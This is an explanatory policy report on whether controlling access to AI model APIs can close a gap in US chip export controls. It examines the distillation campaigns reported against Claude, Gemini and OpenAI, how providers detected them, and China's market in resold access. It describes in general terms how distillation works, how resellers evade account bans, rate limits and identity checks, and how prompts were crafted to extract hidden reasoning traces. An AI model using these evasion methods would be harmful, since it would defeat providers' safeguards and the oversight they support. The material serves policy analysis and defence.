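# Public AI model APIs as a route around compute export controls

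## What compute controls cover and what a model API gives away

An application programming interface, or API, is the paid connection through which software sends prompts to an AI model and receives its answers. The model itself stays on the provider's computers. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google all sell access to their strongest models this way. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the export to China of the advanced chips used to train such models. These compute controls leave a gap, because a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy the chips may still be able to buy a model's answers, which make good training material for a rival model. American officials and companies have therefore begun to police API access with identity checks, caps on use, monitoring of queries and, in June 2026, an export licence. Whether these measures can do for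 APIs what export controls do for chips depends on how chip controls work and what a customer can obtain through an API.

### Chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS has since revised the rules repeatedly. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the first rule with two models for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the H800 for its language model. BIS restricted both chips in October 2023. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which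 AI chips need in quantity, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, the register of foreign bodies to which nobody may supply controlled items without a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to chips made abroad with American technology.

The US has also loosened its controls at times. In August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, the H20, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service (2026) later cited press reports that the US would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

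Governments chose to control chips because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to restrict. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that distinguish computing power from data, algorithms and finished models. Training runs are detectable because they need large sites that use a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a state can keep them from a particular buyer. Computing power is also quantifiable, because the number of arithmetic operations in a training run gives a rough measure of what the resulting model can do. Control is also easier because the chip supply chain depends on so few companies. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* names a handful, among them ASML in the Netherlands, whose machines print circuits onto silicon, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. The same study describes how Washington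 extended its controls from chips to the tools that make them, and then to the parts inside those tools.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that export controls on hardware are reasonably effective when the object is material and traceable. It contrasts this with open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and which resemble encryption software more than centrifuges.

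### The short-lived control on model weights

A finished model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed some weights under export control for the first time. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that the rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending these weights to any country required a licence, with a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 partner countries. But companies from the partner countries could receive them without a licence if they met security standards for storage. The rule excluded open-weight models. It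 also excluded closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling them would achieve little when a better model was free to download.

The same rule capped chip exports to most of the world. Countries that were neither partners nor under an arms embargo could each receive up to 790 million units of "total processing performance" between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included a dashboard for tracking licensed exports against each country's allowance.

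On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited burdens on American firms and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier. The control on model weights remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026, when BIS deleted it in a rule mainly about the remote rental of chips to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

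Even in full force, these controls would not have covered API access. They governed the movement of hardware and model weights, and an API customer receives only text. BIS had also for years taken a narrow view of how its rules applied to online services. In an advisory letter, BIS (2009) told a company that selling computing capacity over the internet fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, and that the provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. A provider still could not knowingly help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons, and Treasury sanctions might bar particular customers. But an ordinary Chinese technology company fell under none of these exceptions, and foreign use of American software services did not generally count as an export until the Commerce Department took a different position in June 2026.

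### Using a model and copying it

Capability can leave through an API in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

One route is ordinary use, in which someone the provider or the government would like to keep out runs the model on their own tasks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite the company's estimate that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and add that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Chip controls had no bearing on the case because the model ran on chips that belonged to Anthropic or its suppliers.

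A developer can also copy a model, the teacher, by training another model, the student, on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it is unauthorised when the teacher's provider forbids it. US officials prefer the terms "adversarial distillation" or "malicious distillation" for the unauthorised kind.

Closing an account cuts off a spy who depends on Claude, but a laboratory that has already collected Claude's answers keeps them, along with the student model it trained on them. A check that catches misuse after a few weeks therefore has some value against the spy and much less against the laboratory. The usual protections against theft don't stop this kind of copying, called distillation, because the laboratory buys the answers instead of breaking in. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a study of how to catch someone smuggling weights out of a data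 centre, leaves distillation out of its scope as a problem that needs entirely different defences.

### How distillation works

A copier first needs prompts that exercise the skills the student should acquire, because the teacher's answers will only show the skills that the prompts call for. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out that good prompts are costly to produce in bulk, so they measure the number of distinct prompts a copier has separately from the number of API calls it can make. A copier with more calls than prompts can ask the same question several times, for instance when an earlier answer was wrong.

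The copier then collects the answers. A prompt and the model's reply make up an exchange, the unit in which companies tend to count these campaigns. The most valuable exchanges include a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. From a trace, the student model learns how to break up the problem rather than just the result. Before training starts, the copier can discard wrong, repetitive or rambling replies on its own machines, where the provider cannot observe the filtering.

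Next comes fine-tuning, which means further training of a model that already exists. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training procedure adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and everything the teacher has written so far. The loss falls as the student comes to find the teacher's answers more predictable. In the older form of the technique, which dates from 2015, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and so got more information out of each example. Many providers now restrict access to those figures, but the formula above needs only the text.

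Developers can now use a teacher model for reinforcement learning as well as imitation. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The teacher can write the tasks, write the tests that check them, or do the grading. The student practises on its own attempts and may improve in ways that no stored answer would have taught it. The API traffic also differs from that of imitation, since a grading request sends the student's work to the teacher and may return only a score and a sentence of comment.

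Libon and colleagues cite DeepSeek results in which models distilled from a strong reasoning model did well on mathematics and coding tests at a fraction of the usual training cost. Most of the saving comes from not having to discover what good answers look like. The teacher model's developer has already paid for the expert-written examples, failed experiments and long training runs needed to do that, and the copier gets the results at API prices.

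A developer that uses distillation still needs chips and skilled staff. Fine-tuning mostly builds on abilities that a model acquired in its earlier and much larger round of training, and a weak student may pick up the teacher's style without its competence, so the developer needs a strong base model. Training one takes a great many chips. Starting from an open-weight model avoids that but limits the developer to what others choose to publish. Reinforcement learning also takes many chips, because the student has to generate large numbers of attempts. And somebody has to design the prompts, clean the data and notice when training has gone wrong. Libon and colleagues treat all the copier's own computing as free, which is a sensible simplification for a study of API defences but not for a study of chip controls, where the question is how much computing the copier needs. Distillation lowers the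 amount of computing needed to reach a given level of capability, by a margin that varies with the base model and the skill, and it works best for a developer that already has a good deal of computing.

### The companies' own limits

No law barred this access, so the companies set their own restrictions. In July 2024 OpenAI began to block API traffic from China, which had never been on its list of supported countries. Blocking by location does little to stop a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused service to any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another unsupported region, wherever the firm operates. The chip rules also depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered.

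Unlike export controls, these are contract terms. The company that wrote them can waive or change them, and they don't bind other providers. A customer who breaks them risks a closed account and perhaps a civil suit. No official checks compliance, and a firm turned away by one developer can try another.

### What an API control would have to do

Chip controls are themselves leaky. Ansari notes that they depend on the ability to verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from renting the same computing power in the cloud, but do not provide that ability. An API control could therefore fall well short of perfection and still match them. It would need its own way to do each of the four things a chip control does: identify the buyer, limit the quantity, follow resale and punish breach.

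Chip sellers have to check who is behind an order. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) lists warning signs that BIS has told sellers to watch for, such as a bulk order to a residential address, or a cloud company that cannot affirm that its customers are headquartered outside China. An API provider sees an account, a means of payment and an internet connection. It may not be able to find out who is really using the model at a cost that makes sense for customers who spend a few dollars a month.

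The quantity of chips is easy to measure because they come in whole units of known power. The closest equivalent for an API is a rate limit, which caps how much one account can query in a given time. That works if each customer has one account. Someone must also decide how many queries are too many, which is hard because a small set of well-chosen prompts may train a student model better than a huge set of careless ones.

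Chips and model answers differ most in how they can be resold. Under the Diffusion Rule, buyers in partner countries had to certify that they would not pass chips on to ineligible companies, and approved data centres had to account for their chips twice a year. Such a count can reveal resale because a buyer who passes on a chip no longer has it. A customer can pass on a model's answers to any number of people and still keep them, so it is unclear what an API provider would count instead. A relay reseller, a business that forwards its customers' prompts through accounts it controls, can also hide who is asking before the model answers.

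WilmerHale's summary of the export rules lists prison, fines and the loss of export privileges among the penalties. Liability often depends on what a seller knew, and the rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid liability just by ignoring signs of a violation. An API provider can close the account. But the account's owner may be a shell company, and the reseller may be in one country and the laboratory that trained the student model in another. A penalty would have to reach at least one of them, or fall on the provider for failing to check.

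## The distillation campaigns against Claude reported in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google had described similar activity on their own services eleven days earlier, in less detail.

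Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories got access through commercial resellers. The resellers ran networks of fake accounts, replaced the ones Anthropic closed, and spread requests across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. One network had more than 20,000 accounts open at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with those of unrelated customers.

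### What each developer wanted from Claude

MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and repairs software over many steps with little supervision, and on the use and coordination of software tools. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If the 13 million exchanges were spread evenly over three months, the redirected share would be about 70,000 a day. The speed of the switch suggests that MiniMax had its prompts ready and its collection automated, and needed only to change the name of the model it was querying. A developer with that setup can start copying a new model the day after its release.

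Moonshot targeted a wider range of capabilities: reasoning and tool use for agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision, and operating a computer through its screen and keyboard. Later it narrowed its aim and tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek's much smaller campaign included prompts that had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which is the grader's job in reinforcement learning. Other prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it step by step. This reasoning may not match how any model reached the answer, but it can still be used as training text. DeepSeek also asked Claude for harmless substitutes for politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thought this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from subjects that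 China censors.

### How Anthropic found the accounts

On its own, a prompt from these campaigns looks like ordinary work that a bank or university department might send. Anthropic published an approximation of one, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights "supported by complete and transparent reasoning". Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

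Even repetition proves little on an API, because an insurer that uses Claude to sort claims will send the same template thousands of times a day with a different claim pasted into it. But the insurer has no reason to divide the work among hundreds of accounts in different names. Query-pattern detection therefore has to cover groups of accounts. The provider links accounts that share, for example, a means of payment, a network address or a rhythm of requests, and examines their combined traffic as though one customer had sent it. Anthropic looks for very large volumes on a few subjects, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what a developer would want for training.

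DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, or spreading requests evenly across accounts so that they go through faster and no account attracts attention. Each account was inconspicuous by itself, but independent customers would be unlikely to behave so uniformly.

Linking the accounts still does not identify the company behind them, because the laboratories bought access through intermediaries and the name and payment card on an account might belong to a reseller. Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence" by correlating IP addresses and examining infrastructure and request metadata. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in Moonshot's case, matched it to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic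 with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other firms in the industry had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic has since built classifiers to detect this kind of traffic, including one for prompts that try to draw out a chain of reasoning, and shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, warned in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that many ways to clamp down on distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity and hinder normal commercial use. Academic researchers, for example, routinely distil commercial models, and companies generally accept this if the result won't compete with them.

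### What a cap on each account would have done

Limiting how many requests each account can make is a weak defence against copying on this scale, because 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. Anthropic's post gives no dates, but Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. An account would average seven or eight exchanges a day over three months, or about 22 a day over one month, and both rates are ordinary use. A programmer working with a coding agent can exceed either figure in minutes, because the agent sends a new request each time it runs a tool and reads the result.

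Traffic per account varied widely around the average. Anthropic said that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means 200 to 900 accounts, each handled between about 3,800 and 17,000 exchanges, or roughly 40 to 190 a day over three months. The remaining accounts, more than 23,000, would have averaged about six a day, presumably with busy and idle accounts among them too. Some accounts also carried more traffic than these figures include, since Anthropic counted only the exchanges it judged to be distillation and at least one reseller was serving other customers through the same accounts.

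The number of accounts that a copier needs under a cap is

N = E / (c × d)

where *E* is the number of exchanges wanted, *c* the daily cap and *d* the number of days available. To collect 16 million exchanges in 90 days, a copier needs about 180 accounts under a cap of 1,000 a day and about 1,800 under a cap of 100. A cap would have to fall below eight a day before 24,000 accounts became too few, and by then it would have driven away a large share of the paying customers.

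A cap on each account's usage can stop anyone from copying a model at scale through one account or a handful. A fairly tight cap would have obstructed Moonshot, at least until it found more accounts. Using more accounts also creates more payment details and sign-up records that the provider could use to link them. But the cap doesn't limit total usage, because the copier chooses how many accounts to use. How much it hinders the copier depends on what another account costs, and resellers had made accounts cheap to replace.

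In a letter to two US senators in June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against it so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the letter reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. If Anthropic's counts are right, this campaign produced more exchanges in about six weeks than the three earlier ones combined, with about as many accounts, and did so after Anthropic had announced its new defences.

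### The disclosures by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made its accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February. According to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect answers automatically, and that networks of unauthorised resellers were helping users evade its controls. OpenAI conceded that the practice had continued and grown more sophisticated despite its efforts to remove offenders. It said most of the distillation it saw appeared to come from China, and occasionally from Russia.

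Press and congressional descriptions of the memo give no number of exchanges or accounts to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI had been making the accusation for a year by then. In April 2025, according to CyberScoop, the same House committee reported that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts with American AI companies. The difference between dozens and 24,000 may reflect real growth, better detection, or the fact that Anthropic was counting the accounts of three developers and their resellers.

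Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), also published on 12 February, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, Google's main model. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and Google believed the prompts were meant to make it reveal the full trace. The prompts included an instruction about the language Gemini should think in. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the traces.

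The campaign Google reported was close in size to the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and less than a hundredth the size of MiniMax's. Google blamed private companies and researchers around the world without naming any, and said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Fox News reported that Google had attributed the distillation partly to "state-aligned actors", but Google's report describes those actors using Gemini for phishing, malware and research on targets. Anthropic told Fox News that it had no evidence of the Chinese government directly coordinating the campaigns against Claude.

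### What outsiders could check

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the matter. It published totals, a description of its methods and one approximate prompt, but no logs, network addresses, list of accounts or error rate for the classifiers that sorted distillation from other traffic. Its comparison with MiniMax's product plans drew partly on public material, but nobody else could repeat it without the dates of the traffic. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the openly published model Olmo 3, noted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Anthropic had not confirmed whether the laboratories used the API, the chat application or its coding product. Anthropic said that resellers spread traffic over its API and cloud platforms, but it did not break down any of the three campaigns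 by route.

There are decent reasons for some of this reticence. Resellers could use published indicators to work out what to change, and naming individual researchers would expose them to consequences on one company's word. The cloud providers and authorities that received the technical indicators were better placed to judge them than the public. Still, a reader in February 2026 had to take both the counts and the attributions on trust. None of the three developers had replied to Fox News when it published its story.

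Commentators soon cited the disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as support for one another. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, treats OpenAI's memo as corroboration of the pattern Anthropic found. The House Select Committee on China set all three disclosures side by side in its April 2026 report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. The disclosures overlap less than this suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic both named DeepSeek, and both described intermediaries that hid the source of requests. Anthropic was the only named source for the volumes and for the role of Moonshot and MiniMax.

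Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic made the disclosure while Washington was debating whether to tighten or loosen chip controls, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the most vocal supporters of tightening. The Commerce Department had relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip only the month before. Fast progress by Chinese laboratories suggested that the controls were not working. Anthropic argued in its post that this progress was not evidence against the controls, because it depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and distillation on this scale itself required advanced chips. In January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model caused alarm in the United States, Amodei had declined to take a position on reports of distillation and had accepted DeepSeek's account of how it trained its models.

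The motive is plain enough, and it is a good reason to be wary of the policy claims but a weaker reason to doubt the traffic figures. An American company hoping to alarm Congress would have done best to blame most of the copying on DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that politicians know. Anthropic listed DeepSeek first but attributed less than 1% of the exchanges to it. Google's account is even less useful for lobbying about China, since it doesn't mention China in connection with distillation. But it has its own slant. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called it a self-assessment "that frames the company as the victim and the hero".

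Much of the public reaction concerned fairness. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported widespread mockery of Anthropic, which had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. They had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train Claude. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. This history weakens Anthropic's standing to complain, but it doesn't affect whether the 24,000 accounts existed or who used them.

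### How much the answers were worth

Lambert accepted Anthropic's figures but expected the campaign to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major release. Lambert considered 150,000 samples barely enough for a substantive experiment in training a language model. The work probably came from a small team that much of the company knew nothing about. DeepSeek probably didn't use Claude as a live grader during reinforcement learning either, because the access was spread over too many accounts.

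Lambert considered the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns to be on a different scale. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would together have yielded between 150 and 400 billion tokens, most of them for MiniMax. Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be quite reasonable, so the campaigns could have meaningfully improved a model. Lambert also thought a laboratory short of chips would find it far easier to get into a forbidden API than to smuggle in tens of thousands of processors.

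Quantity is a crude measure, however. Lambert noted that a particular teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, and researchers have to work out why case by case. A teacher's text also can't replace the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning. For these reasons Lambert did not regard distillation as crucial to what the Chinese laboratories had achieved. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, an essay published in June 2026, grants that text from frontier models gives a student an efficient start in reasoning, but argues that commentators have oversold the effect and that Chinese laboratories would not slow down much without distillation.

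For Anthropic, Klein told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but admitted that the company could not quantify them precisely. Klein argued that developers increasingly gain their lead from reinforcement learning after the initial training, and that distillation extracts the results of that work. This is compatible with Lambert's point about reinforcement learning, because a student model that begins with good examples of tool use still needs reinforcement learning but starts it from a better position.

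The small DeepSeek figure is also a minimum, because it covers only what one provider detected. Lambert acknowledged that outsiders could not tell how much the laboratories had drawn from Claude undetected or from other American models. OpenAI was complaining in the same month about DeepSeek's activity on its own service. Small samples can also sometimes improve a model substantially. VentureBeat reported that researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington had built a reasoning model in early 2025 with 26 minutes of training and less than $50 of computing credits. However, they started from a capable open-weight model, and DeepSeek already had strong reasoning models of its own by 2026, so it had less to gain from a sample of that size.

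Toner took a middle view, telling the Senate that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models and that this clearly helped them, but that public information did not show by how much. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they kept so close behind, and put at least equal weight on other factors, including real innovation by Chinese engineers and other ways of acquiring American secrets. Lambert observed in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that the best open-weight models had become strong enough to serve as teachers themselves, which leaves developers with less need to query Claude or GPT.

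## The Chinese market in resold access to American models

The resellers that supplied DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are part of a much larger retail trade. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, wrote in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026, that the customers include students, professors, hobbyists and engineers at technology companies. They buy from relay resellers, which Chinese developers call transfer stations. Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House were wrong to present this trade as something a few laboratories had built to extract American models.

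The customers could use Chinese open-weight models for free, but academics and engineers interviewed for WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* preferred Claude for writing code and were eager to try each new version.

### From account merchants to buyers

The supply chain starts with merchants who obtain accounts in bulk and suppliers who provide the foreign phone numbers and payment cards the accounts need. Relay operators pool these accounts on servers outside China. They send each customer's prompt to the American provider through one of the accounts and pass the answer back. Some of their customers are small retailers, who buy access wholesale and resell it to the public. The final buyers are individual programmers, companies that use the models internally, and developers who build them into their own products.

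Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain. Most participants handle one or two stages and never meet the people who handle the others, so an operator who loses accounts can buy more from the same merchants and keep the same customers. In a column for ZDNet Korea, *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓* ("China's token grey market"), Ahn Kwang-seop (2026) describes businesses that specialise in replacing closed accounts within 24 hours.

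The trade is fairly open. In October 2026, The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* described an ordinary office building in Haidian, a Beijing district with many universities and technology companies. One occupant said that six of the roughly 30 tenants were selling Chinese customers access to American models. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, a Lawfare study by Feldman, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao (2026), draws on the same reporting. The resellers advertise publicly online and take payment in yuan through the phone apps people in China use to buy groceries.

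Some resellers have moved on from collecting personal accounts. They have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States that sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud division, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). The article summarises a Korean newspaper's account of The Information's findings. These contracts are useful to resellers because providers expect corporate customers to send a lot of traffic on behalf of many people.

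### How a reseller can charge less than the provider

Relays usually charge about one yuan for usage that would cost a dollar at official prices, according to Qian. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, this is about 14% of the official rate. Some charge 10%, or even 5%. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 relays in June and found that the ten cheapest had median discounts between 94.1% and 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Claude usage for 425 yuan, or about $60.

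Customers whom Anthropic refuses to serve can pay much less than those it accepts, even though a ban normally raises prices because smugglers charge for their risk. Relays keep prices low partly by getting access for less than the official API price and partly by selling something other than what they advertise.

Promotional credit is the cheapest legitimate source of access. Anthropic gives new API customers $5, which adds up over thousands of accounts. Resellers also buy other customers' unused allowances and use discounts meant for companies and universities.

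Shared subscriptions probably allow larger savings. Anthropic's top consumer plan costs a flat $200 a month and permits usage that would cost far more through the API. Most subscribers presumably don't use everything they pay for, but a relay can fill the unused hours with other people's work. If the customers sharing a plan consume usage worth *V* dollars at API prices, the relay's cost for each official dollar of usage is

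c = 200 / V

A relay that charges 10% of the official price therefore covers the cost of the subscription once its customers have used $2,000 worth in a month, or $4,000 worth if it charges 5%. The provider bears the difference because it priced the plan for one person.

Fraud can bring the cost close to zero. Qian describes accounts paid for with stolen cards. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, adds payments that the buyer later reverses and customer-service chatbots that unrelated companies have left open to abuse. Those companies then pay for the model. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from fraud.

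### Whether the relay supplies the model it advertises

A relay can also save money by sending the prompt to a cheaper model and labelling the answer as Claude's. The customer sees only text and a model name, and the relay controls both. Two academic teams have tested for this substitution.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 relays from the code that researchers had published with their papers. Some 187 papers had used these relays, most of them by authors in China and other places with restricted access. The team tested three of the relays with eight models each, comparing the answers to a set of probing questions with the typical answers of known models. This method was right 96% of the time in trials where the team knew which model was running. In 11 of the 24 combinations of relay and model, the answers did not match those of the advertised model.

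The best-known result from this audit is a poor example of model swapping. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical examination questions through the official API and about 37% through the relays. Qian cites the drop as evidence of swapping and describes the audit as covering all 17 services. But Zhang and colleagues tested three relays, and on all three the answers to the probing questions matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. They suggest that the relays may have run the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Customers would still have received much worse answers, but a check of the model's identity would not have detected the problem.

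*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The team chose questions that the genuine model usually answers correctly and cheaper models often get wrong, asked each one five times, and compared the relay's score with the official API's. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different results from the official API for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The worst relay got 41% of the Claude questions right, compared with 100% for the official API, and did about as badly when the team retested it about two weeks later.

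The test can miss a relay that substitutes only some of the time. When Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that sent a quarter of its GPT-6 Astra questions to a cheaper OpenAI model, their method flagged only 4% of the simulations. They also found that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. They could check the account balance at one of these relays, and the customer had paid for the excess. The real discount can therefore be smaller than the advertised one. The sample left out relays without an English interface, so it probably missed most of the sellers that Qian and Lenhard describe.

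Substitution accidentally gives American providers a little protection against copying, because a laboratory that thinks it is buying Claude's answers may be training on those of a small Chinese model. But a laboratory is more likely to notice than a student with a coding assignment, since it has the staff to run tests like these, and it can then move to a better supplier.

### How large the market is

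The most widely quoted figure comes from Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for security teams. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and that the total grew to more than 80,000 as the search continued. Nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two related open-source programs. The increase could reflect better searching as well as new relays.

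Servers can outnumber resellers, because one reseller may run dozens and some Chinese developers run a private relay to keep strangers from reading their prompts. Ahn says The Information put the number of resellers between thousands and tens of thousands. IANS, two steps further from the original report, gives only the upper end of that range.

Team Cymru also examined a group of 304 relays on American servers. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to these relays, sending about 14 terabytes and receiving more than seven. An address can belong to one programmer, a whole office or another reseller, so the number of people could be much higher.

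Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4. Markovic notes that this ratio could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, although Team Cymru could not read the prompts. Ordinary programming with a coding agent produces a similar imbalance, because the agent sends the model long files and the session history each time and often gets back only a few lines. The download volume is also modest. At about four bytes per token, 1.4 gigabytes of plain text would be some 350 million tokens, while Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on about 20 billion. Compression and gaps in the monitoring make this a rough comparison, but these 17 relays alone don't look like the source of a major training set.

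Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relays and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value tracks an ordinary currency. The share of customers who pay with it may be far lower. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise above normal in the days after an American company releases a new model. This rise is equally consistent with a laboratory hurrying to copy the model, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, and with thousands of programmers wanting to try it. Chainalysis acknowledges that it cannot determine the cause from its data.

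The evidence shows that the trade is large and widespread, but it is not enough to estimate how much distillation happens through relays, because none of these figures measures how many prompts pass through them or what share of those prompts are used to train rival models.

### What the provider can see

When a prompt arrives through a relay, Anthropic sees the relay's account and the address of its server. If the relay bought the account from a merchant, the registered owner may not know the relay exists. An identity check can show who opened an account, but not who wrote the prompt. Sellers have also adapted to passport checks, in some cases by recruiting people in poorer countries to pass them.

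A reseller's ordinary customers make the others harder to detect, as they did in the network that Anthropic described in February. Any relay that pools accounts will show some of the signs that led Anthropic to the campaigns it reported, so these signs can identify a relay but can't show whether its customers are building a rival model or fixing a website.

Anthropic's terms forbid resale to China, so it can close the accounts in either case without proving distillation. But legitimate businesses also forward other people's prompts. Some have contracts with providers to sell access to many companies' models through a single connection, and thousands of applications send their users' questions to Claude. A shell company with a business contract can look much like one of these. To tell them apart, the provider would have to know who its customers' customers are, which few software companies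 try to find out.

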